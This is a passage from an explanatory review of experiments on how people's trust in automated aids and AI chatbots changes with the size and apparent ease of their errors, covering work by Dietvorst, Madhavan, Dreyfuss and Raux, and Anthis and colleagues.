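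That is hard to reconcile with the flower predictions. Someone with an *a* of nearly 0.5 should have predicted four spotted petals, because five becomes the best choice only when *a* is below about 0.22. Some participants had more extreme preferences than the average, and about a quarter of those in Study 2a lowered their rating at the first unit of error and never again. But this group is too small to account for the 68 per cent who predicted the mode. Many of the others may have taken "predict" to mean "name the most likely outcome", a possibility Dietvorst himself raises. Predictions at the mode are therefore weaker evidence than the ratings of how people judge errors.

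Ratings dropped much more sharply in a companion study. Participants read that a man named Jim bets on a die landing on 1, and they rated how happy he would be with each result. The first unit of error lowered ratings by 5.25 points, and no later unit lowered them by more than 0.20. However, a bet on 1 loses whether the die lands on 2 or 6, so these ratings probably reflect the rules of betting more than numerical error. Dietvorst likewise suspects that dice games lead people to apply an all-or-nothing standard.

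Ratings are also limited by the bottom of the scale. A participant who gives the lowest possible rating to an error of two cannot give a lower one to an error of five, which makes the later steps look smaller than they are. The averages in Study 2a stayed well above the bottom of the scale, but some individuals may have reached it.

### Choosing a model for money

Dietvorst's last five studies avoid this problem because participants chose which predictions to rely on for a cash bonus. In Study 3a, they first watched two models make nine predictions each. One model was perfect eight times and off by nine once, while the other was off by one eight times and off by eight once. Although both choices had the same expected bonus, 87 per cent of participants chose the model with eight perfect predictions.

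This result is weaker evidence for diminishing sensitivity than it looks, because the popular model also had the smaller average error (1.0 against 1.8). Anyone with an *a* below about 1.7 should prefer it, including people whose sensitivity to error does not diminish. The same is true of Study 3b, where the bonus shrank with the square of the error and 87 per cent again chose the model that was more often perfect, although it paid about six cents less on average. Both studies show that people do not judge a model by its squared error, even when doing so would earn them more, but neither shows that *a* is below 1.

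Study 3d provides a better test because both of its models were off by one on average. Participants tried to predict the output of a "number machine" from three inputs, and after each of 20 attempts they saw the right answer and a model's prediction. For half of the participants, the model was always off by one. For the others, it was right half the time and off by two the other half. All participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus, which fell by ten cents for each unit of error.

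The expected bonus from either model was 90 cents, but 36 per cent of participants relied on the model that was always off by one, while 51 per cent relied on the one that was sometimes perfect. A person with *a* = 1 has no reason to prefer either model, and one with *a* = 2 should prefer the model with constant small errors. Only an *a* below 1 predicts the difference Dietvorst found.

Refusing the model was usually a mistake, because participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model during practice. However, people may have avoided the model that got none of its 20 answers right because it looked broken, rather than because they were adding up penalties. The study included only errors of zero, one and two, so it cannot show whether sensitivity keeps falling for larger errors.

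People also limit how much error they will accept for an occasional perfect answer. In Study 3c, one model was always off by one. The other made ten predictions, of which two were perfect, four were off by four, and four were off by eight. Only someone with an *a* below 0.128, who hardly distinguishes between small and large errors, should prefer the second model. Ninety-two per cent chose the first. So the claim that being wrong matters more than how wrong holds for moderate trade-offs, such as two errors of one against a single error of two, but few people ignore the size of errors altogether.

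### Why sensitivity might diminish

Dietvorst suggests several causes and expects that more than one usually applies. The first is perception: people notice a given change in a light or a weight less when the light is already bright or the weight already heavy, and they may perceive numbers in a similar way. The difference between an error of zero and an error of two would then seem larger than the difference between errors of 20 and 22.

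Coarse memory would have a similar effect. Someone who has watched a model make 20 predictions may remember each one only as right, close or way off, and the exact size of a way-off error would then no longer affect their trust.

Competition may also explain this view. When people compete to predict the same football score, the winning prediction will probably be nearly perfect, so the difference between two large errors rarely affects anyone's rank. People who want to show that they have mastered a subject may also feel that only a near-perfect answer does so.

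Finally, people may have learned their standards from contests and tests that reward only the best or most exact answers. Another Chicago Booth article describes a finding that fits this idea. Participants who had heard that an algorithm usually fell short of their own performance goal stuck with human forecasting, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. They compared the algorithm with that goal instead of with the human alternative.

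None of the 16 studies isolates one cause, but some possible causes fit particular results poorly. Memory can hardly explain the happiness ratings, because participants could see each error as they rated it. Perception does not easily explain why people predicted the mode, because they would first have had to imagine the errors that each possible answer might lead to.

The effect of using an aid for longer depends on the cause. If people remember errors only coarsely, diminishing sensitivity should be stronger in a screener who looks back on a month of using her software than in one who has just seen its latest score. Diminishing sensitivity should instead vary between jobs if it comes from learned standards, with accountants perhaps less tolerant of small errors than weather forecasters. There is little evidence yet for or against either prediction.

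### From satisfaction to trust

Much of this evidence concerns satisfaction with a prediction rather than trust in an aid. Participants in Study 2a rated their happiness with an imagined prediction of their own, with no aid involved. Satisfaction is a reaction to the last prediction, but trust also depends on what that prediction suggests about the next one. A person might therefore be almost as unhappy with an error of four as with an error of five and still conclude that a program that makes the larger error needs repair.

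The bonus choices come closer to measuring trust because they measure reliance. But participants in Study 3d may have trusted both models equally and preferred to gamble on a perfect score. Dietvorst did not ask them to rate their trust after the 20 practice rounds, which would be needed to find out.

Dietvorst also left harm largely aside, because he set out to study what he calls pure predictions, which have no consequences beyond the error itself. He warns that preferences about real outcomes may outweigh preferences about error. Harm often rises in jumps as errors grow. If a flood wall stands 40 centimetres above the forecast river level, an underestimate of 30 centimetres does no damage, but with an underestimate of 50 centimetres the streets flood. The people who live behind the wall will care a great deal about those 20 centimetres, whatever their *a* for errors in general.

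Diminishing sensitivity to larger errors does not conflict with the finding by Freel and colleagues that a severe misclassification reduces trust more than a minor one, because a wrong label has no numerical size. A person can trust a forecast that is 22 degrees off almost as much as one that is 20 degrees off, and still lose far more trust in a classifier after a dangerous mistake than after a trivial one.

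*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports no sign of diminishing sensitivity, but the survey was about the number of errors rather than their size. It asked 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that make judgements such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Participants said how many wrong judgements in 100 they expected and how many they would accept. Acceptance rose less and less as people expected more errors, which could itself be seen as a kind of diminishing sensitivity.

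The number of predictions may matter too. Dietvorst has not yet found a setting in which most people show constant or increasing sensitivity to error, but his participants usually judged or chose a prediction for a single occasion. He suggests that people who set a policy for many predictions at once might give large errors more weight, as model builders do. An airport manager buying software to screen a million bags could therefore want a different balance of errors from a screener looking at one bag.

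### Larger faults in the pasteurisation plant

Researchers have long attributed a similar finding about trust itself to the early process-control experiments. Lee and Moray (1992) and Muir and Moray (1996) used similar simulated pasteurisation plants, and in both, operators' trust reportedly became less and less sensitive to faults as the faults grew larger. This would be valuable support, because the operators rated their trust in automation they were using at the time.

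The equation that Lee and Moray fitted to their data does not show this pattern. Raeth and Reising (1998) reproduce it in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force. Lee and Moray coded their four fault sizes as 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of using percentages, and the equation subtracts 0.74 points from trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, for each step in the code. The table gives the resulting immediate loss, counting a plant without a fault as 0.

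| Average fault size | Code | Immediate loss of trust | Loss per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.22 | 0.07 |
| 35% | 4 | 2.96 | 0.15 |

Any evidence that sensitivity fell must come from the operators' ratings, because the equation uses evenly spaced codes for unevenly spaced fault sizes and would give the same loss of trust at every step whatever the operators felt. Taken literally, it implies that each of the first 15 percentage points of fault size lowers trust by about 0.05 points and each of the next 20 lowers it by about 0.11 on average, the reverse of diminishing sensitivity. Moray also told Raeth and Reising that the faults varied at random around these averages, so operators never saw a fault of exactly 15 or 35 per cent.

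Faults in such plants also differed in predictability. In Muir and Moray's experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one. An operator can learn to correct for a pump that always delivers 30 per cent too little by setting it higher, but not for one that sometimes delivers 10 per cent too much and sometimes 10 per cent too little. If the larger faults were also easier to anticipate, operators could have seemed less sensitive to size because they were responding to predictability.

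Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and got a different pattern of results. They were testing the order in which different aspects of trust develop, so their replication does not settle whether trust falls by less with each further increase in fault size. The process-control work is compatible with this diminishing sensitivity, but Dietvorst's number machine is a cleaner test, although it measured reliance rather than trust.

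## The view that mistakes on easy tasks cost the most trust

A screener may think much worse of baggage-screening software for missing a knife on top of the clothes than for missing one behind a laptop, even though both misses are the same size if the software only draws boxes around suspected threats. A mistake that almost nobody would make seems to show that the aid is incompetent, while a mistake on a hard case may only reflect the difficulty of the task. Madhavan argues in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that screeners become much less likely to trust software when they see it make "easy" errors that they would not have made themselves.

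### Easy misses in a target-detection task

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this idea in two experiments in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Some trials were much easier than others. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. The second experiment also compared misses with false alarms, and the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones.

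In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people who had seen it make errors only on difficult ones. Whether the errors were misses or false alarms made little difference.

So the distrust spread from the easy trials, where people hardly needed the aid, to the difficult ones, where they did. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones, yet people overruled it on difficult trials more than they overruled the aid that missed difficult targets.

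People who had seen easy errors also lowered their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target. For example, a screener might score each bag's suspiciousness from 0 to 10 and normally stop bags that score 6 or more. If she lowers the cutoff to 4, she will find more knives but search many more harmless bags. In the experiments, the lower criterion led to poorer performance overall.

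An error on an easy task may therefore do most of its harm indirectly. The screener catches the knife on top of the clothes herself, so the software's miss does no immediate harm. Suppose, though, that the software judges 80 of 100 difficult bags correctly, and she would judge 60 correctly on her own. If the easy miss leads her to ignore the software, she will make 20 fewer correct decisions on those bags than if she had followed it.

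The groups may also have seen different numbers of errors, as in the overtaking experiment that Sanchez describes. This matters most in the second experiment, where some aids erred on easy trials as well as difficult ones. If the errors on easy trials were added to those on difficult trials instead of replacing some of them, people may have trusted these aids less simply because they made more mistakes. People may also have noticed errors more often on easy trials than on difficult ones.

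Madhavan cites later work with Wiegmann in which errors on easy tasks reduced trust even though the aid was more accurate overall than a person working alone. People seemed more sensitive to these errors when the aid was introduced as a "novice" than when it was introduced as an "expert". Madhavan attributes this to low expectations of new technology. If surprise alone explained the loss of trust, we would expect the opposite result, since an elementary mistake is more surprising from an expert.

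### What a failure reveals about ability

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose what they call the ability model to explain why a miss on an easy image would make people doubt an aid's judgement of a difficult one. In this model, people sum up an agent, whether human or machine, in a single quantity, its ability, rather than keeping a separate record of its performance on each kind of task. They revise their estimate of that ability after each success or failure.

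Suppose an agent is either able or weak, and succeeds at the following rates.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Able agent | 95% | 50% |
| Weak agent | 60% | 10% |

An observer who has seen nothing yet thinks the two types equally likely. Then the agent fails an easy task. Able agents do this 5 per cent of the time and weak agents 40 per cent, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this agent is able falls from 50 per cent to 11 per cent:

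0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11

If the agent had failed a hard task instead, the chance would have fallen only to 36 per cent, because able agents often fail those too:

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.90) = 0.36

Before the failure, the observer would have given the agent a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on a hard task, halfway between the rates for the two types. After it fails a hard task, she gives it 24 per cent, and after it fails an easy one, only 14 per cent. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found this pattern. Errors on easy trials made people distrust the aid on difficult ones.

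Successes, by contrast, are stronger evidence of ability when the task is hard. Passing an easy task raises the chance that the agent is able from 50 to 61 per cent, while passing a hard one raises it to 83 per cent. A success on a hard task can therefore at least partly make up for a failure on an easy one. An agent that fails one easy task and passes one hard task has a 38 per cent chance of being able, and a second hard success raises that chance to 76 per cent.

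In Dreyfuss and Raux's notation, p(θ, δ) is the probability that an agent of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ. It rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They add a condition about ratios, which explains why the difficulty of a failed task matters. In the example, able agents pass easy tasks only 1.6 times as often as weak ones but pass hard tasks five times as often, so success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability. Weak agents fail easy tasks eight times as often as able ones but fail hard tasks only 1.8 times as often, so failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability. The paper's inequality for failures is reversed, which looks like a slip because the printed version contradicts the prediction that Dreyfuss and Raux go on to test.

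In Madhavan's account of easy errors, the operator compares the aid with herself because she sees the target it missed, a comparison that the model does not require. A screener might conclude that the software is poor, or only that it is worse than she is, and the second conclusion would be enough to make her overrule it.

### When the same inference misleads

The ability model is reasonable for people. A child who cannot add 7 and 5 will almost certainly struggle with algebra. Most modern standardised tests estimate a pupil's ability in a subject with statistical models that satisfy the same conditions.

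Researchers have long known that machines can struggle with tasks people find easy and do well at tasks people find hard, a mismatch called Moravec's paradox. Anthis and colleagues still describe AI this way in 2026. In their experiment with AI-drawn diagrams, however, people who had seen errors on easy tasks and people who had seen errors on hard ones did not differ significantly in how much they would pay.

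If a good machine fails 10 per cent of tasks and a poor one fails 40 per cent, regardless of how hard people find them, then any single failure lowers the chance that a machine is good from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. An observer who applies the human success rates will overreact to an easy failure, putting the chance at 11 per cent, and underreact to a hard one, putting it at 36 per cent.

Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection: people assume that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for the machine. They allow for different degrees of it:

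perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). If 80 per cent of people get a problem wrong but an AI gets it wrong only 20 per cent of the time, a person with λ = 1 expects the AI to get it wrong 80 per cent of the time, and a person with λ = 0.5 expects 50 per cent.

In the model, λ depends on how much the person knows about the machine. She starts by assuming that its difficulties resemble human ones, then adjusts this assumption using the information she has. The noisier that information, the less she adjusts. If its variance is three times the variance of her starting assumption, λ is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. An engineer who has tested the baggage software on thousands of images should therefore project human difficulties onto it less than a screener on her first day with it.

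For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error or a bias. Most users know little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so the human order of difficulty may be the best guide they have. Someone who learned about each type of task separately would avoid false generalisations but need far more examples. Which approach works better depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for the machine match those that are hard for humans.

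Projection also happens between people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a non-native speaker who makes basic grammatical mistakes. A listener may wrongly take them as a sign of poor education, because the same mistakes would be a sign of it in a native speaker.

### Beliefs about ChatGPT on school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty differed between people and an AI. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, and measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly, and the adults 67 per cent. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult got right.

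Dreyfuss and Raux had participants answer 11 questions and estimate the chance that another agent had answered each one correctly. The agent was ChatGPT for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for 222. The researchers paid small bonuses for accurate estimates and never mentioned how hard the questions were for people. They kept the two groups separate, so those who judged ChatGPT did not hear about human test-takers.

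On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80 per cent of questions right, which was very close to its actual rate. But they expected about 90 per cent on the easiest questions and about 65 per cent on the hardest, although its actual rate hardly changed. Each extra 10 points of difficulty for humans lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about 3 points and their estimate for a random person by 6 to 7 points.

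Dreyfuss and Raux think the smaller slope for ChatGPT, which may look like partial projection with a λ of around one half, partly reflects a belief that machines are better at mathematics in general. To check, they looked at the tenth of the human group with the highest expectations of other people and found a slope of about 3.5 points, close to the slope for ChatGPT. This is suggestive, but no estimate can exceed 100 per cent, so someone with a very high average cannot have a steep slope. A group selected for high averages will therefore tend to have a shallow slope whatever its members think about difficulty.

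Participants made these estimates before they saw a mistake. The next stage, which had slightly different numbers of participants, is more relevant to trust. Participants estimated the agent's chance of success on one hard question. They then saw the agent pass or fail a different question, from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and again estimated its chance on the first question.

Estimates fell more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, as the ability model predicts. The table shows the approximate differences in percentage points. Each figure is Dreyfuss and Raux's regression estimate multiplied by the average gap in difficulty between the easy and hard questions that participants saw.

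| | Extra fall after an easy failure | Extra rise after a hard success |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 | 13 |
| Random person | 11 | 16 |

The most relevant estimate for easy mistakes by an AI is also the smallest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points. The effect is therefore probably real but may be slight. Participants reacted much more to the difficulty of ChatGPT's successes than to the difficulty of its failures.

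Part of the reason is that the failed questions differed in difficulty by only 68 points, compared with 80 for the successful ones. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because each point of difficulty also had a smaller effect after failures. Dreyfuss and Raux offer two explanations. Easy and hard failures may differ less in what they reveal about ability. Alternatively, people may generalise directly between similar questions. Everyone was predicting performance on a hard question, so a failure on another hard question was more relevant than a failure on an easy one, which would partly cancel the effect of the easy mistake. If so, easy mistakes should lower people's expectations on other easy tasks more than this experiment could detect.

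Participants who judged ChatGPT saw a screenshot of its answer, while those who judged a person saw only the option that the person had chosen. When ChatGPT failed, participants may therefore have seen its bad reasoning too. Both groups spent about the same time on the page, which Dreyfuss and Raux take as a sign that the extra text made little difference.

The experiment used the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Current AI is far more capable, so ChatGPT's results on these questions do not describe it. The experiment is evidence about people, who expected how hard a question is for humans to predict an AI's performance even when it did not. That tendency may also have become stronger or weaker, since many more people now have long experience of what AI does well and badly.

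People also limit how far they generalise. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people used a language model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. People seem to judge ability by field, so a chatbot that gets a sum wrong might lose little trust as a judge of poetry.

### Delegating problems to a person or an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people may never correct a false assumption about difficulty, even if they use an aid every day and see many of its successes and failures. They imagine someone who has both easy and hard tasks to assign, and who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI. If she sees the AI outperform people on the hard tasks, she concludes that it is more able than people and so must be better at the easy tasks too. If she sees it do worse than people on the easy tasks, she concludes that it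 is less able and stops using it altogether.

Dreyfuss and Raux look for a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which a person makes the best choice given her beliefs, and those beliefs are the best explanation, within her model of the world, of the results that choice produces. With full projection, using the AI for only one type of task is never an equilibrium, even when it would give the best results. Using no AI is always an equilibrium, because the person then sees nothing that could change her mind. They also show that as AI improves, people who project can be expected to adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

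In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw after each whether it had been solved. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved 78 per cent of them, and half were hard, with people solving only 23 per cent. The AI solved 66 per cent of each type. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each type. Their options had the following expected results.

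| Final decision | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for all problems | 13.2 |
| People for all problems | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Dreyfuss and Raux tried to change the degree of projection by varying how they presented the AI. People who think of a machine as humanlike should be more likely to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for it. One group saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and whose example answers appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box", with instructions that avoided any reference to humans.

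Thirty-four per cent of the people who worked with Morgan gave it all the problems at the end, compared with 15 per cent of those who worked with the black box (p = .016). Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent of the black box group (p = .046).

These percentages come from small groups of 59 and 58 people, so the difference in full adoption is about 20 people against 9. Dreyfuss and Raux had already run the experiment with 150 and 159 people. Many of those participants misjudged which problems people found hard, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" before running it again. In the earlier, larger sample, fewer people also gave everything to the black box, but the black box did not lead more people to the best choice. The effect on full adoption therefore has more support than the improvement in decisions.

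The black box may also have lowered full adoption by making the AI seem less capable in general, since participants expected less of it at the outset. But when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations, the difference in full adoption was still about 20 percentage points. They also found that people's beliefs about the AI's performance on easy and hard problems were more closely correlated with Morgan than with the black box, where the two beliefs were unrelated by the end of the 60 problems. This difference is more direct evidence that the humanlike presentation led people to think of the AI as having a single ability.

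Full adoption can have causes other than projection. Suppose a participant gives half of the 30 easy problems to people and half to the AI. People should do 12 points better, but with only 15 problems each, the standard error of that difference is about 16 points. Roughly one time in four, the AI would look at least as good by luck. Choosing the AI for everything also lost participants little more than one success in 20. Chance should affect both groups alike, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it probably explains why some people in each group chose the AI for everything.

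The theory of full projection also only partly fits the results. It implies that nobody would settle on using the AI only for hard problems, yet more than half the participants did so even with Morgan. Most people seem to project to some degree but can still learn that an AI has an uneven record.

In the experiment, the AI failed a third of the problems that people found easy, yet a third of those who worked with Morgan still trusted it with more easy problems. Under the ability model, this can happen because the AI's many successes on hard problems can outweigh its failures on easy ones. A person who projects may therefore trust the machine too much, rather than too little, if she has mostly seen it do impressive things. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this could help explain why some studies find algorithm aversion while others find that people prefer algorithms to human judgement.

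### Useless answers to parents' questions

Dreyfuss and Raux ran their last experiment outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that people were already using. The chatbot, Dewey, is on ParentData.org, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares each question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. Staff had checked all the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake was to give good advice on the wrong subject.

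Some of these mistakes look more sensible than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably misread the question the first way and hardly the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of answers that were about equally useless but differed greatly in how reasonable the misunderstanding behind them seemed. They asked parents how useful each answer was, and separately how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. They ended up with five pairs, each from two users who had asked for the same thing in different words.

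The experiment had 905 participants, nearly all of them parents or expecting a child. Everyone saw three useful answers and then two useless ones, which were either reasonable or unreasonable mistakes. After each answer, they estimated how often Dewey was right and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Unreasonable mistakes lowered the estimates by 80 per cent more than reasonable ones did, and trust by 75 per cent more.

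At the end, participants could take a link either to the chatbot Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Forty-nine per cent chose the chatbot after reasonable mistakes and 39 per cent after unreasonable ones (p = .005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the reasonable-mistakes group and 1.3 per cent of the unreasonable-mistakes group asked Dewey a question (p = .045). These were about 15 and 6 people, so the figures for actual use are much less certain than those for the choice of link.

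This is the strongest of the three experiments on trust itself, because it measured trust ratings, perceived accuracy and behaviour, and all three moved in the same direction. The baby-food and car-seat answers also came from the same chatbot, so at least one of the two groups must have misjudged how good Dewey was. Users rated its answers as very useful overall, which suggests that those who saw the unreasonable mistakes were too harsh.

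It is less clear that the experiment is about easy tasks. Both parents wanted the same information, so in that sense the task was equally easy, but one answer strayed further from a good one. Dreyfuss and Raux define a reasonable answer by its similarity to a correct answer, so an unreasonable answer is something like a large error, measured in meaning instead of degrees or dollars. A supporter of the view that larger errors reduce trust more could cite the result with some justification, particularly as both answers were equally useless and so did equal harm.

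The wording of the questions may also have affected trust. If one parent phrased the question vaguely, readers may have blamed the parent for the misunderstanding and forgiven Dewey. A reasonable mistake could then preserve trust because it seems to be someone else's fault, without readers making any judgement about the chatbot's ability.

### Telling people what an aid finds hard

If easy mistakes reduce trust because people draw the wrong conclusions from them, better information should help. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson suggested giving operators specific information about an aid's limitations, so they could tell when it was likely to be more accurate than they were. A screener who knew that her software sometimes missed knives in plain view but was good at finding them behind laptops would have less reason to overrule it on cluttered bags.

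Madhavan later tested a related remedy on 40 students, who searched 400 X-ray images of luggage for knives. An automated system gave its diagnosis after each image and was right 70 per cent of the time in one half of the task and 90 per cent in the other. Some students read a text that explained how the system worked and described it as new and yet to establish its credibility. Their trust averaged 6.90, compared with 5.59 among students who had read nothing about the system.

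The description raised trust, but this does not necessarily mean it helped people judge when to trust the system. Only a fifth of the images contained a knife, so a student who called every bag safe would have been right 80 per cent of the time, more often than the system in its weaker half. The experiment also did not vary the difficulty of the images the system got wrong, so it cannot show whether information makes people react less strongly to mistakes on easy images.

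Developers could instead change which mistakes a chatbot makes, as Raux proposes in an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025). Many companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and Raux suggests that these ratings could take into account how much each mistake damages trust. A chatbot trained this way would make fewer mistakes of the baby-food kind, so users would trust it more even if it made as many mistakes in total. That might correct an undeserved loss of trust in a system like Dewey, but it would also keep users from losing trust in a bad chatbot.

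## Evidence that mistakes on easy tasks do not change use

People who think less of an aid after it makes an elementary mistake may still use it as before. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues with AI-drawn diagrams, people paid less to use the tool when it made more errors, but whether those errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. The researchers had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would make the tool seem less predictable, and that people who dislike risk would therefore pay less to use it.

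### Ten demonstrations and eight bids

The 577 participants, all U.S. adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from prompts that someone else had supposedly written. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a complication such as a fork. Before each result appeared, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents for each correct guess.

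The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. The failures fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others, so one group saw the tool get the five simplest wrong and the five most complex right, while another saw the reverse. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which made these patterns easier to spot. At the end, participants saw a summary showing the percentage of diagrams the tool had got wrong.

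Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams: two easy, four moderately difficult and two hard. Each successful attempt earned them 50 cents. They wrote these prompts themselves and saw no results until the end, so their results could not affect later bids.

| Errors seen | Success rate shown | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
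| 3 of 10 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

Both decreases were significant (p = .009 and p = .028). The difficulty of the failed diagrams mattered much less. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones (p = .161). This gap was 2 cents after a single error and 1 cent after three or five, although Anthis and colleagues had expected it to widen when people saw several errors.

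One of their tests seems to favour the view that easy errors are worse, but it would probably have given the same result even if difficulty had no effect. They predicted that easy errors would lower bids at least as much as two additional hard errors would. They counted this as confirmed if bids after three easy errors were less than 5 cents above bids after five hard ones, which they were. The 5-cent margin was larger than the average effect of two additional errors, which lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents.

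### From a bid to an expected success rate

Economists call this bidding procedure the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, after the three researchers who published it in 1964. A bid above or below what an attempt is worth to the bidder can only hurt her. Suppose an attempt is worth 25 cents to her. If she bids 15 cents and the price turns out to be 20, she misses the chance to buy the attempt for 5 cents less than it is worth to her. If she bids 35 cents and the price is 30, she pays 5 cents too much.

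If bidders are risk-neutral (they care only about their average winnings), their bid divided by 50 cents is the chance of success they expected. The last column of the table shows these implied rates, which are lower than the success rates people had just seen and much closer together. When the rate people saw fell by 40 percentage points, the implied rate fell by only 12.

Participants could have bid less because they doubted their own prompts. Someone who expected her prompts to work only 60 per cent as well as those in the demonstrations would bid 27 cents after seeing one error, which matches the average bid. But she would bid 21 cents after three errors and 15 cents after five, and actual bids fell much less than that. The ten demonstrations may instead have only partly changed what participants already thought of AI.

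The procedure may also understate differences in value. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people an object to sell and told them exactly what it was worth if they kept it. The best asking price was that value or one unit more. On average, people asked for 54 units when the object was worth 30 and 73 when it was worth 60, so a difference of 30 units in value became a difference of 19 in price. Only 14 of the 150 named one of the best prices. Späth concludes that the method is unreliable for measuring what one thing is worth to people but suitable for comparing two.

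Späth's instructions were minimal, and people who spent longer reading them did better. Anthis and colleagues gave a short tutorial, and none of their participants reported confusion. But those participants' bids varied much less with the displayed success rate than the prices in Späth's study varied with value.

### How large an effect the bids could have missed

The bids varied little, but they still fell by 2 cents when the tool made five errors instead of three. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of difficulty that runs from bids about 1 cent higher when the errors were on easy diagrams to bids 3 or 4 cents lower. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but putting the errors on easy diagrams could still lower bids as much as two more errors would.

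Earlier work also suggests that the effect should be small. In the school mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, a failure on an easy question lowered people's expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. That difference is worth 2.5 cents to a risk-neutral bidder. If bids respond to difficulty as weakly as they responded to the number of errors, the expected gap in bids is less than 1 cent. Anthis and colleagues found a gap of a little over 1 cent, so the effect sizes in the two experiments are more similar than their p-values suggest.

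The diagrams also covered a narrow range of difficulty. Most adults got the hardest mathematics questions wrong, but almost all would be able to copy seven boxes and a fork. A failure on such a diagram may therefore have looked almost as elementary as a failure on three boxes in a row.

Averaging could also hide an effect, because the main comparison combines all eight of each person's bids, on both easy and hard diagrams. Someone who has seen the tool fail on easy diagrams and succeed on hard ones might bid less on the easy ones and more on the hard ones. The table shows invented bids, in cents, from people who respond this way.

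| | Two easy diagrams | Four middling diagrams | Two hard diagrams | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After easy errors | 15 | 23 | 31 | 23 |
| After hard errors | 35 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

These people react strongly to the pattern of errors, but their averages match the real ones. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of whether easy errors make people distrust the tool in general, but it cannot detect whether they begin to use it for different tasks.

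Separate averages for the two hard diagrams would allow a closer comparison with Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, whose participants overruled an aid on difficult trials after it had missed easy targets. Easy errors should lower bids on the hard diagrams if they cause the same distrust there, but raise those bids if people learn the pattern of errors instead.

### Results that point the other way

Another result in the same experiment suggests that easy errors do some damage. Before and after the tasks, participants responded to four statements about how well they expected AI to perform for them, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". The change in their answers was 0.09 points less favourable after easy errors than after hard ones (p = .036). However, the test was one-sided, and a one-sided test can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value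 of about .07. The statements were also about AI in general, so they only indirectly measure what participants thought of the diagram tool.

Anthis and colleagues found a much larger difference among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, including news and films. Those who had seen five easy errors bid roughly 10 cents less than those who had seen five hard ones. There was no such difference among people who followed AI more often. Perhaps they already knew that AI can fail at simple things, so they learned little from seeing it fail on a three-box diagram.

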